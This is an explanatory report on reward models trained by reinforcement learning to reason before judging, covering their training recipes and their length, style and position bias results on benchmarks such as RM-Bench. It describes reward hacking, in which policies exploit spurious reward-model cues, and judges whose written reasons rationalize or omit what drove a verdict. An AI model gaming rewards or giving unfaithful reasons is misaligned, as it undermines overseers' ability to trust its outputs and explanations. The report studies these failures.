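# Reasoning reward models trained with reinforcement learning and their results on bias tests

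## What these reward models do and what counts as a bias

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers so that further training can push the language model towards the better ones. This training is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each and shifts towards the outputs that earned higher numbers. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the number the reward. In 2025 several groups used reinforcement learning to train the reward models themselves to reason in writing before they say which of two answers is better. The main families of these models are DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1, J1 and JudgeLRM. Their developers report higher accuracy and verdicts that depend less on the length, style or order of the answers.

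Some tasks don't need a reward model, because a program can compare a maths answer with the known result or run code against tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who introduced DeepSeek-GRM in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, point out that outside such tasks the criteria are more varied and there is often no reference answer. For example, nobody can write a rule that recognises a good condolence letter. People can grade one, but they are slow and expensive, and a training run needs a great many grades, so a reward model grades the answers instead.

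The policy learns whatever earns reward, so if the reward model gives extra credit for long answers, the policy learns to write long answers. Researchers call this reward hacking; *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes it as optimising for spurious correlations in the reward model instead of the intended behaviour. A survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, gives a reason to expect it to worsen as training goes on: the policy drifts towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the reward model has to extrapolate. So a bias that lowers a benchmark score by a point or two may do more harm in training.

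### Scalar, generative and reasoning reward models

A scalar reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs only a number, *r(x, y)*. Developers usually make one by adding a small output layer to a pretrained language model and fitting it to pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that the preferred answer *y_w* beats the rejected answer *y_l* at

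P(*y_w* beats *y_l*) = σ(*r(x, y_w)* − *r(x, y_l)*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises this probability across the data. Nothing in the formula tells the model why people preferred an answer. If they chose the longer one more often than not, length is a usable predictor, and the model may well use it.

A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, and a program then extracts a verdict or score from it. Any chat model becomes one when prompted to compare two answers, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". Liu and colleagues also describe a semi-scalar model, which writes a critique and outputs a number alongside it. They stress that text has a practical advantage, since a generative model can produce several different judgments of the same answer, which the user can add up or put to a vote. A scalar model gives the same answer the same score every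 time.

A reasoning reward model is a generative reward model trained to reason at length before giving its verdict. The four families are trained to do this with reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and a verdict, a rule compares the verdict with the known preference, and the update reinforces outputs with the correct verdict. Reasoning makes judging much slower. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model with 8 billion parameters to judge with or without reasoning first. It took about 0.12 seconds to name the better answer without reasoning and 27 seconds with it.

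### Judging in pairs and judging one by one

Most of what follows uses an example from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A user asks which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. The short, correct answer reads "0.9 > 0.11." The padded, wrong answer reads "After detailed examination of the decimal values, 0.11 is greater than 0.9."

In pairwise judging, the reward model receives two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it gives each answer its own score, for example 9 and 2 out of 10, and the answer with the higher score is preferred. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends pointwise models when each answer needs its own score and pairwise models when only the ranking matters.

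The choice also affects which biases are possible. A judge that sees one answer at a time, as scalar reward models normally do, can't be biased by the order of the answers. Pointwise scoring doesn't always rule out this bias, though. DeepSeek-GRM gives each answer its own score but reads all the answers in one prompt, so Liu and colleagues shuffle them between samples to keep their order from affecting the scores.

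### Bias and error

Suppose a judge picks the padded answer. It may lack the arithmetic, and take 0.11 for the larger number because 11 is larger than 9. Or it may have the arithmetic and still give way to the phrase about detailed examination. Zhou and colleagues separate these cases with a formula, which in simplified form is

J = f(Q, Z, C).

J is the judgment, Q is the quality of the answers at the task, Z is their irrelevant features, such as tone, length or formatting, and C is the context in which the judge sees them, such as their order or a remark in the prompt. For an ideal judge, J depends only on Q. A judgment bias is a systematic change in J when Z or C changes and Q stays fixed. A judgment error is a wrong estimate of Q, caused by a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for mixing the two up. One of their examples is an answer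 stating that the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 equals 36. Earlier work classified a judge's failure to catch such a mistake as "fallacy-oversight bias", but it is a judgment error, because the judge got the arithmetic wrong.

Telling an error from a bias requires testing the same pair twice, with the padding and without it. A judge that picks 0.11 both times is making an error, while one that picks it only when the padding is there has a bias. JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou and colleagues built, makes this comparison by taking the pairs that a judge first got right and counting how many it gets wrong after the insertion. A bias must also be systematic. Many judges sample their text at random and sometimes change a verdict when the input hasn't changed, so only a shift in one direction counts as bias.

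In practice, the line is less clear than in the formula, partly because length is sometimes relevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that some of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information in the longer answer, and that no correction should remove that part of the correlation. The two kinds of failure are also related. A judge that cannot determine Q can rely only on Z and C, so improving its arithmetic will probably make it look less biased, even if its preference for long answers doesn't change.

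### Length, style, position and distraction

Length bias is the tendency to favour the longer answer even when its quality is equal or worse. The padded answer above tests for it.

Style bias is the same tendency applied to presentation, such as bold type, headings, lists or a confident tone. Zhou and colleagues call the formatting part "beauty bias" and put the wrong claim about 0.11 under a bold heading that introduces an analysis. The cue can be as small as an exclamation mark, which is one of the features that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for.

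Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order. The usual test swaps the two answers, and a change in the preferred answer is called a verdict flip. *ReflectRM* (2026) gives credit for a pair only if the model picks the better answer in both orders, a measure called position-consistent accuracy in this report. On a balanced test, a judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time but scores zero on this measure, while one that picks at random scores 25%.

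Distraction bias is a change of verdict caused by an irrelevant sentence. For example, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tell the judge that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter. The idea goes back at least to *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), an early catalogue of judge biases. In the formula, length and style belong to Z and position belongs to C. A distracting sentence belongs to Z if it is in the answer and to C if it is in the surrounding prompt.

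### Why reasoning might help

A judge that writes 0.9 as 0.90, and then writes that ninety hundredths is more than eleven hundredths, has worked out which number is larger before the wording of the answers can affect its verdict. As the verdict depends more on Q, it depends less on Z and C.

Jayarao and colleagues offer the most direct support. They ran Alibaba's small open Qwen3 models as judges, with reasoning on and with it off. They then altered the input to the 4-billion-parameter model in six ways. Its average consistency was about 85% without reasoning and 91% with it. Consistency rose from 83% to 91% when the order of the answers was swapped, from 74% to 83% when the worse answer was padded, and from 89% to 94% when an irrelevant sentence was added.

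Their breakdown by task suggests that the gain comes from tasks where the judge was less accurate without thinking. On reasoning problems, the thinking mode raised accuracy from 77% to 96% and consistency under swapping from 76% to 96%. On ordinary chat, the model was already right 95% of the time without thinking, and consistency under swapping was the same in both modes to two decimal places. The simplest reading is that the judge relies on the order of the answers when it cannot tell which is right, and that thinking lets it tell more often. That would be a real benefit, but it would come mostly from the judge making fewer errors.

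*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split between factual questions and human preferences. It compared DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without explicit reasoning. On factual questions, an irrelevant sentence changed R1's accuracy by at most four points. On one set of human preferences, adding the same kind of sentence to the better answer cut R1's accuracy from 68% to 56% and V3's from 70% to 40%. Reasoning helped in both settings, but a good deal of the bias remained where there was no fact to check.

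The extra reasoning does not always improve the verdict. Wu and colleagues compared their model's quick verdicts with its reasoned ones on JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs with objectively correct answers. Only the reasoned verdict was right in 25.7% of cases, and only the quick verdict was right in 18.1%.

### Why it might not

The written reasoning may only justify a first impression. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a model already confident in its answer gains little by deriving it again, so limited computing power creates pressure to reason less and to discount any reasoning that contradicts that answer. A judge initially swayed by "detailed examination" could then write a fluent defence of 0.11. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for the systematic production of plausible but unfaithful reasons. Training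 on verdicts alone does not rule this out, because a correct verdict earns the same reward whether the reasons given are sound or invented.

Judge models can give reasons that leave out what influenced their choice. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached false dates to pairs of answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. None of the justifications mentioned a label. But the prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the reason could not affect the choice. Reasoning reward models reason before they choose, so the result applies to them only in part.

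Experiments on the internal activations of reasoning models give more direct evidence, but their results conflict. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to call a software tool. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and in some cases it could predict the decision before the model wrote any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often supported the new decision. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied models that can act or abstain, reports nearly the reverse. Through three quarters of the reasoning, its probe predicted the decision no better than the input text alone did, scoring 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.976 only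 at the end. None of these models was comparing two answers, so it is still unclear how often a reasoning judge decides before it reasons. Bias tests avoid this problem by measuring only verdicts. If padding does not change which answer the judge picks, it does not harm the ranking, whatever reasons the judge gives.

### Three grades of evidence

Developers' own bias tests are the weakest grade of evidence. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that developers pick the competitors, usually re-score those competitors themselves, and choose which benchmarks to report. It cites a review of 76 papers that claimed to solve certain equations faster with machine learning than with conventional methods, 60 of which had understated how well the conventional methods did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning,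 most of which had underreported the models' scores before training, leaving the size of the improvement unclear. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared when budgets, prompts and dataset versions were matched. These cases concern maths and similar tasks, not reward models, but a claim that training made a judge less biased depends on the same before-and-after comparison.

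Re-runs by rival developers, who use the model as a baseline for their own, are better evidence than the developers' own tests, though they tend to lean against the model. A rival has little reason to flatter the baseline, so a good score is strong evidence, but a poor one may come from an unsuitable prompt or the wrong sampling settings. It is also necessary to check that the rival re-ran the model, because a copied figure still comes from the developers' own test. Liu and colleagues mark which of their baseline figures they reproduced and which they took from published reports. The comparison table of Wu and colleagues has JudgeBench scores for DeepSeek-GRM and J1 but a blank for RM-R1, which suggests that they copied at least some of the figures.

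The strongest grade of evidence is a test by a group with no competing model. Such a group is free to report that its own prediction failed, as *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large audit of judges, did. It predicted that three thinking judges would all keep position bias, measured as the distance from an even split between the two positions, below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

Unfortunately, groups of this kind tend to test general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1, and Jayarao and colleagues examined Qwen3. Zhou and colleagues, who count as rivals because they also train judges, covered 18 judges but none from the four families. Results like these are evidence about reasoning judges in general, but they are not outside evaluations of the 2025 reward models, which start from different models and are trained differently. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, for example,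 is built on Google's Gemma 2 despite its name.

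## How the four families are trained

All four families learn to judge through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 alongside a maths model. The judge is the policy that GRPO trains. The families differ in what the judge writes, where the training pairs come from and what earns reward besides a correct verdict. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

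| Family | Starting models | Examples for reinforcement learning | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma 2 (27B), DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16B) | 237,000 | Public and internal preference data; known maths answers |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (7B, 14B and 32B each) | 64,000 or about 72,000 | Public preference data |
| J1 | Llama 3.1 (8B), Llama 3.3 (70B) | 22,000 | Synthetic pairs with one deliberately worse answer |
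| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B) | 100,000 | Scores from GPT-4 |

### GRPO

Suppose a judge reads the two answers about 0.9 and 0.11 and writes four judgments of them. It samples its text at random, so the judgments differ: three pick the short, correct answer and one picks the padded, wrong one. With a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1. GRPO turns each reward *r_i* into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

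*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*).

Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each correct judgment gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The update makes the text of the correct judgments more likely and that of the wrong one less likely. If only one of the four had been correct, its advantage would have been 1.73, so a correct judgment changes the judge more on a hard pair, where few attempts succeed, than on an easy one.

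When every judgment in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Very easy pairs therefore waste computing power. Liu and colleagues filtered DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning data to remove items that a smaller model judged correctly in all three attempts.

The full objective, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, set it out, averages this quantity over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of each judgment:

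min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*) − β·KL.

The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the updated judge divided by its probability when the judge wrote it. Clipping the ratio, to between 0.8 and 1.2 in RM-R1, limits how much one batch can change the judge. KL measures how far the judge has drifted from a reference copy of itself, usually the version from before reinforcement learning, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Every token in a judgment shares the same *A*, so when bad reasoning happens to reach the right verdict, training reinforces the reasoning too.

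Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the scale of the reward, so the rewards of 1 and 0 in J1 produce exactly the same advantages as the +1 and −1 in DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1. When Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a negative reward for wrong verdicts while training the 8B model in *J1*, its score rose from 42.0 to 44.9 on JudgeBench and fell from 48.3 to 42.0 on FollowBenchEval, a test with only 205 pairs. They interpreted the overall result as a slight loss. If they divided by the standard deviation in the usual way, most of the difference is probably due to chance, and gaps of a few points between other versions of these judges could easily be due to chance too.

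### Correctness rewards and bias

A correctness reward compares the judge's verdict with the label and has no term for bias, so a bias lowers the reward only on pairs where it leads to the wrong verdict.

Chen, Li and colleagues give a formal version of this point. They imagine a robust feature of the input, which always indicates the right verdict, and a trivial feature, which usually does. Length could be a trivial feature. If the two features disagree on a share δ of the inputs, a judge that relies on the trivial one has an accuracy of 1 − δ, and switching to the robust one raises its accuracy by δ. They use this to argue that reinforcement learning discourages shortcuts more than imitation does. They reason that developers filter imitation data for good examples, where the shortcut seldom fails, while reinforcement learning also includes inputs where it fails.

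The algebra is right, but this kind of trial and error helps a reward model less than it helps a model solving maths problems. A judge explores by writing new judgments of the same pairs and never generates new pairs, so the dataset fixes δ. If the longer answer were better in every training pair, δ would be zero for length, and a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never lose reward, however many judgments it sampled.

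A more realistic problem is a cue that is usually right. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of the pairs that a judge cannot otherwise decide. Guessing at random on those pairs earns an average reward of 0, while picking the longer answer earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so GRPO will teach the judge to prefer longer answers there. To remove the incentive, the longer answer must be wrong as often as it is right on these pairs. The choice of training pairs therefore matters more for bias than whether a wrong verdict earns 0 or −1.

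Chen, Li and colleagues found an extreme example in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a public collection of pairs. In every pair from one of its sources, only the rejected answer contained a formatting marker that opens a chat turn. A judge could have earned full reward on these pairs by looking for the marker. Chen, Li and colleagues removed the whole source, which was mostly maths and code and made up about 30% of the collection. Liu and colleagues list the same collection among DeepSeek-GRM's training data. They describe relabelling and filtering other datasets, but not removing this source.

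### DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek-GRM reads a question and one or more answers. It first writes principles, which are weighted criteria for that question. It then critiques the answers against those principles and finally gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

The principles help only if they are good. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write principles and kept those that led to correct scores. On a set of difficult chat pairs, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles, 75.9% with its own unfiltered principles and 77.8% with the filtered ones. Liu and colleagues therefore train the judge to write principles instead of just asking it to.

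The model first learns by imitation from about 1.07 million general instruction examples and 186,000 judgments that an older DeepSeek model wrote. Liu and colleagues sampled three judgments per item, discarded the wrong ones and dropped items on which all three were right. For some items they also put the correct verdict in the prompt. Judgments from these prompts sometimes skipped the critique, especially on reasoning tasks, presumably because the model could give the verdict without working it out.

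In the reinforcement learning stage, a judgment earns +1 if the best answer scores higher than all the others and −1 otherwise, so a tie for first place earns −1. When there is only one answer, the judge marks it 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and the judgment earns +1 if the mark matches the label.

This stage raised scores only slightly. With a single judgment and no random sampling, the average over four benchmarks rose from 68.8 after imitation to 69.9 after reinforcement learning. With one randomly sampled judgment, it rose from 67.8 to 67.9, and with eight judgments combined, from 69.3 to 70.6. The DeepSeek-GRM versions with 236 and 671 billion parameters had no reinforcement learning, so their scores are not evidence about its effect.

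To combine judgments, DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores that each answer receives:

*S_i* = *s_i,1* + *s_i,2* + … + *s_i,k*.

A second model, the meta reward model, can filter the judgments first. This scalar model estimates whether each judgment is correct, and by default only the half it rates highest counts. With 32 judgments, the average score was 71.0 without the filter and 72.8 with it.

Liu and colleagues give an example with three judgments of two JavaScript functions, one of them correct. The first judgment scored both functions 8. The other two, with the functions in the opposite order, scored the correct one 9 to 5 and 10 to 7, so it won 27 to 20 in total. The meta reward model gave the tied judgment by far the lowest rating. But the correct function scored higher only when it came first, and a mild preference for the first answer would produce the same pattern.

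Shuffling the order of the answers between judgments roughly averages out a preference for one position. If the judge adds a point to whichever answer comes first, each answer gets the extra point about half the time. The judge is still just as biased, and each single judgment still favors the first answer. Shuffling also doesn't correct a preference for long answers, because changing the order doesn't change their length.

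The standard prompt may encourage length bias. One of its four general criteria is "Level of Detail", and an answer that gives only a simple conclusion without an explanation counts as "Not Detailed", which is worth 1 or 2 points out of 10. The correct answer "0.9 > 0.11." would therefore score low on this criterion, though the judge can still prefer it on other grounds. But the training data also include OffsetBias, a 2024 dataset built to make automatic judges less biased.

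### DeepSeek-GRM's claim about bias

Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that DeepSeek-GRM beats existing methods "without severe biases". In the body of the paper, they make clear that by this they mean uneven results across domains, such as doing well on maths and badly on safety, rather than bias from length, style or order.

DeepSeek-GRM scores more evenly across two benchmarks than a scalar reward model trained from the same base model on nearly the same preference data, partly because it is worse where the scalar model is strongest. On a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, the scalar model scored 66.7 and DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the scalar model scored 57.9 and DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0.

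The KL penalty has a similar purpose. Liu and colleagues tried penalty coefficients (β) from 0 to 0.08 and chose the highest. When β was too small, the judge tended to collapse on a few subsets, such as ordinary chat, and to favour other domains. These results don't suggest that the penalty reduces length bias. Because it discourages any departure from the reference model, it will tend to preserve a preference for long answers if that model has one.

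### RM-R1

RM-R1 reads two answers and picks the better one. The versions that start from ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models first classify the task as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning task, they solve the problem themselves and then compare both answers with their own solution. On the decimals question, they would work out that 0.9 is larger before assessing either answer, which should make padding matter less.

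For a chat task, the judge writes a rubric, weights each item, justifies the weights and then compares the answers. In one example, about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It chose the answer with fewer errors, which was also the longer one, so the example does not show whether the rubric protects against length bias.

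These versions are first trained to imitate about 8,700 reasoning traces. Chen, Li and colleagues generated the traces with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about a quarter reached the wrong verdict. They gave each failed trace to OpenAI's o3 along with the correct verdict, and o3 wrote a corrected version. Roughly 2,000 of the traces were therefore written with the verdict already supplied, which is also what led to skipped critiques in DeepSeek-GRM's data. The versions that start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen skip this stage because those models have already learned to reason at length.

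In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, RM-R1 produces seven judgments per pair and receives a reward of +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. Chen, Li and colleagues also tried rewarding the correct format and saw no significant difference. Their β is 0.001, an eightieth of DeepSeek-GRM's, so training can move RM-R1 much further from its reference model, either towards a bias or away from one.

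The main measure against length bias is a set of 8,504 OffsetBias pairs, about 12% of the full training set, which Chen, Li and colleagues label as chat data on length bias. Their effect depends on the other 88%. If longer answers usually win there, a preference for length earns less reward with the OffsetBias pairs than without them, but it may still earn more than no preference. Removing the pairs with the formatting marker is a clearer improvement, because relying on the marker gave the right answer on every one of those pairs.

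### J1

J1, from Meta, also reads two answers, reasons and names the better one. Its training pairs contain no human preferences. Whitehouse and colleagues took 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 5,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. For a maths problem, the rejected answer is one with the wrong result. For a chat prompt, a language model writes a slightly altered version of the request, and its answer to that version becomes the rejected answer. If the user asked for three vegetarian dinners, for example, the altered request might leave out "vegetarian", and the rejected answer might be a well-written menu with chicken in it.

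This method could help with style bias because the rejected menu may be as long and polished as the preferred one. The judge then has to check it against the request. But if the model that wrote the answers gave longer ones to the original requests than to the altered ones, length will predict the label here too.

The judge writes five judgments per prompt, and each receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. To counter position bias, the training data includes every pair of answers in both orders, and both orders go into the same batch. A judge that favors the first answer is then right in one order and wrong in the other. GRPO reinforces the judgments that pick the better answer, whether it comes first or second. Since position doesn't predict the correct verdict across the two orders, the judge can increase its reward only by attending to the answers.

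If the judge picks the first answer in all five judgments, they all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair in either order. The method can therefore correct a tendency to favour one position, but not one that never varies. The basic reward also treats the two orders as separate tasks. Whitehouse and colleagues tried a stricter reward that requires both verdicts to be correct, as well as a pointwise version of J1 that never sees two answers together.

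J1's prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. Whitehouse and colleagues compared two prompts and found similar overall results, but both prompts contain this instruction, so the comparison does not show whether it works.

### JudgeLRM

JudgeLRM, from the National University of Singapore, reads two answers, reasons and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained it with reinforcement learning alone, without an imitation stage. Its reward has four parts:

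- **Format:** 1 if the reasoning and scores are in the right places, −0.5 if a score is outside the range and −1 for severe errors.
- **Relation:** 2 if the scores put the answers in the same order as the label does, and −1.5 otherwise.
- **Absolute:** 1 if both scores match the label exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the two scores are off by no more than 2 points in total.
- **Confidence:** 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as large as in the label.

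Suppose the label gives the correct decimals answer 9 and the padded one 2. A judge that gives the same scores receives the maximum reward, 4.2. Scores of 8 and 3 yield 3.6, while 10 and 1 yield 3.8, so the confidence part slightly favours exaggerating the gap. Reversing the scores to 2 and 9 yields −0.5. On PandaLM, a test with human labels, removing the absolute and confidence parts of the reward lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 75.1 to 70.4.

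JudgeLRM's labels come from GPT-4, which matters more for bias than the details of the reward. JudgeLRM gets the highest reward when it reproduces GPT-4's scores, including any points GPT-4 gave for length. The absolute part of the reward makes this worse than a simple correctness reward would, because even when GPT-4 ranked two answers correctly, the judge gets more reward for copying an inflated score for the longer one.

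The only explicit measure against bias is the prompt's instruction to "avoid order, length, style or other bias." The sentence before it lists "level of detail" among the criteria, so the judge has to reward detail while ignoring length. No part of the reward measures whether the judge follows the instruction.

Chen, Hu and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge for longer reasoning. They added 0.2 to the reward if the reasoning was longer than 120 tokens and subtracted 1 if it reached the maximum length. The F1 score on PandaLM fell from 75.1 to 71.3, although the share of verdicts that agreed with the human labels stayed at 78.3%. They conclude that encouraging longer reasoning does not help. The experiment does not show whether JudgeLRM has length bias, a preference for longer answers, since a judge can reason at length and still pick the shorter answer.

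### Which models others can test

Outsiders can evaluate a model much more easily when its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. Chen, Li and colleagues state that RM-R1's code, data and models are public, and Chen, Hu and colleagues link to the weights of the 7B JudgeLRM. The July 2025 version of the J1 paper describes only the 8B and 70B Llama models. It gives their prompts and training settings but doesn't link to their weights.

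Liu and colleagues promised to release DeepSeek-GRM. When Chen, Li and colleagues compared it with RM-R1, they described it as not open-weighted and copied its scores from the original paper. Whitehouse and colleagues also copied its scores, so neither comparison is an independent evaluation of DeepSeek-GRM.

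## Style and length on RM-Bench

The developers of RM-R1 and J1 both tested their models on RM-Bench, which measures whether a judge still picks the correct answer when the wrong one looks better. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark because earlier ones often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a judge could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In most RM-Bench pairs, the same model writes both answers, and style varies separately from content.

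### Construction

One prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The short versions of the two answers differ by a single word. In the correct one, the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and in the wrong one it illustrates quantum entanglement.

The benchmark covers chat, math, code and safety. For chat, Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o answer factual questions and then insert an error into each answer, and human annotators checked both versions. For math and code, they drew several GPT-4o answers to each problem and checked them against known results or unit tests to find a correct and an incorrect one. The safety prompts include 284 harmful requests, where the correct answer is a refusal, and 157 harmless requests that sound harmful, where the refusal is the wrong answer. An uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful answers.

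Each answer comes in three styles. By default, GPT-4o writes a detailed answer with Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists. It then removes the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarises that to make a concise one. Correct chat answers average 423 tokens with Markdown and 40 in the concise version. The averages for code are closer, at 664 and 503, probably because most of the answer is the program itself. Length is therefore a much stronger cue in chat than in code.

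The paired answers don't match exactly in length, even within a style. Detailed plain-text chat answers average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong, which slightly disadvantages a judge that favours longer answers.

The only style features RM-Bench varies are length and Markdown. It doesn't cover other biases, such as that of a reward model Liu, Yao and colleagues mention, which strongly preferred code with no explanation. Because one answer in every pair is wrong, RM-Bench also can't show which of two equally good answers a judge would choose.

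### From nine accuracies to one gap

Each prompt has three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons, and the accuracies on these form a 3×3 matrix. This example uses invented numbers for a judge that favours long, formatted answers.

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
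|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer concise | 75 | 40 | 30 |
| Correct answer detailed | 90 | 74 | 50 |
| Correct answer detailed, with Markdown | 95 | 85 | 76 |

Both answers have the same style in the three diagonal cells, and the mean of those cells is Normal accuracy, (75 + 74 + 76) / 3 = 75. Below the diagonal, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, so a preference for elaborate style helps the judge. The mean of those cells is Easy accuracy, (90 + 95 + 85) / 3 = 90. Above the diagonal, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and the mean is Hard accuracy, (40 + 30 + 50) / 3 = 40.

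The style gap is Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy, here 50 points. The overall score is the mean of the three accuracies, 68.3. A judge that scored 70, 68 and 67 would have the same overall score but a style gap of only 3 points, so the overall score alone doesn't reveal a style bias.

The gap can also mislead on its own. A judge that always picks the more elaborate answer has a gap of 100, but a judge that is always right and one that flips a coin both have a gap of 0. SOLAR-10.7B, a small chat model, has a negative gap because it favoured the plainer answer, scoring 57.5 on Easy and 69.4 on Hard. Opposite biases can also cancel. SteerLM-70B has an overall gap of only −6.0, but its gap is −27.5 in chat and +24.0 in math.

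Liu, Yao and colleagues looked for evidence that RM-Bench scores matter in training by comparing four reward models with the policies that others had trained on them. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat produced policies whose results depended less on style. On math, code and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and policy performance was 0.55, which is suggestive at best because the p-value was 0.07.

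### RM-R1 and JudgeLRM

Chen, Li and colleagues report Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy for every version of RM-R1 and for many other judges. In the table, "distilled" marks the versions of RM-R1 that start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and "Qwen" marks those that start from ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models. The last column, *s*, estimates how strongly each judge favours the more elaborate answer, and the calculation is explained after the table.

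| Judge | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Style gap | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 70.9 | 47.0 | 1.31 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 78.0 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 67.3 | 23.1 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 83.4 | 75.6 | 58.7 | 72.5 | 24.7 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted | 83.1 | 77.6 | 64.7 | 75.2 | 18.4 | 0.49 |
| JudgeLRM | Reasoning | 73.2 | 66.2 | 54.8 | 64.7 | 18.4 | 0.41 |
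| RM-R1 7B, Qwen | Reasoning | 79.2 | 71.7 | 59.7 | 70.2 | 19.5 | 0.47 |
| RM-R1 32B, Qwen | Reasoning | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 79.1 | 15.9 | 0.49 |
| RM-R1 7B, distilled | Reasoning | 75.9 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 72.4 | 7.8 | 0.19 |
| RM-R1 32B, distilled | Reasoning | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 83.9 | 12.8 | 0.48 |

The scalar model INF-ORM and the 7B Qwen version of RM-R1 have almost the same overall score (70.9 and 70.2) but very different style gaps (47.0 and 19.5). When the wrong answer has the better style, INF-ORM is right less than half the time, while the best version of RM-R1 is right more than three quarters of the time.

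The comparison with INF-ORM favors RM-R1, because INF-ORM had one of the larger gaps of the scalar models that Chen, Li and colleagues tested, although it had the highest overall score. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, also a scalar model, has a gap of 23.1 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general chat model with no special training as a judge, has a gap of 18.4, smaller than that of the 7B Qwen version of RM-R1. In the distilled versions of RM-R1, the gap grows with model size, from 7.8 points at 7B to 11.8 at 14B and 12.8 at 32B.

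The JudgeLRM figures come from an outside evaluation by a competitor. JudgeLRM's Normal accuracy is the lowest in the table and its Hard accuracy is only 54.8, though its gap of 18.4 looks respectable next to INF-ORM's. A judge that often fails to identify the right answer has less accuracy to lose when style favors the wrong one.

### Fewer errors or a weaker preference for style

A smaller gap can come from a weaker preference for style or simply from fewer errors. A simple model separates the two. Let *q* be the strength with which a judge favours the correct answer and *s* the strength with which it favours the more elaborate one, both on the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula. Then

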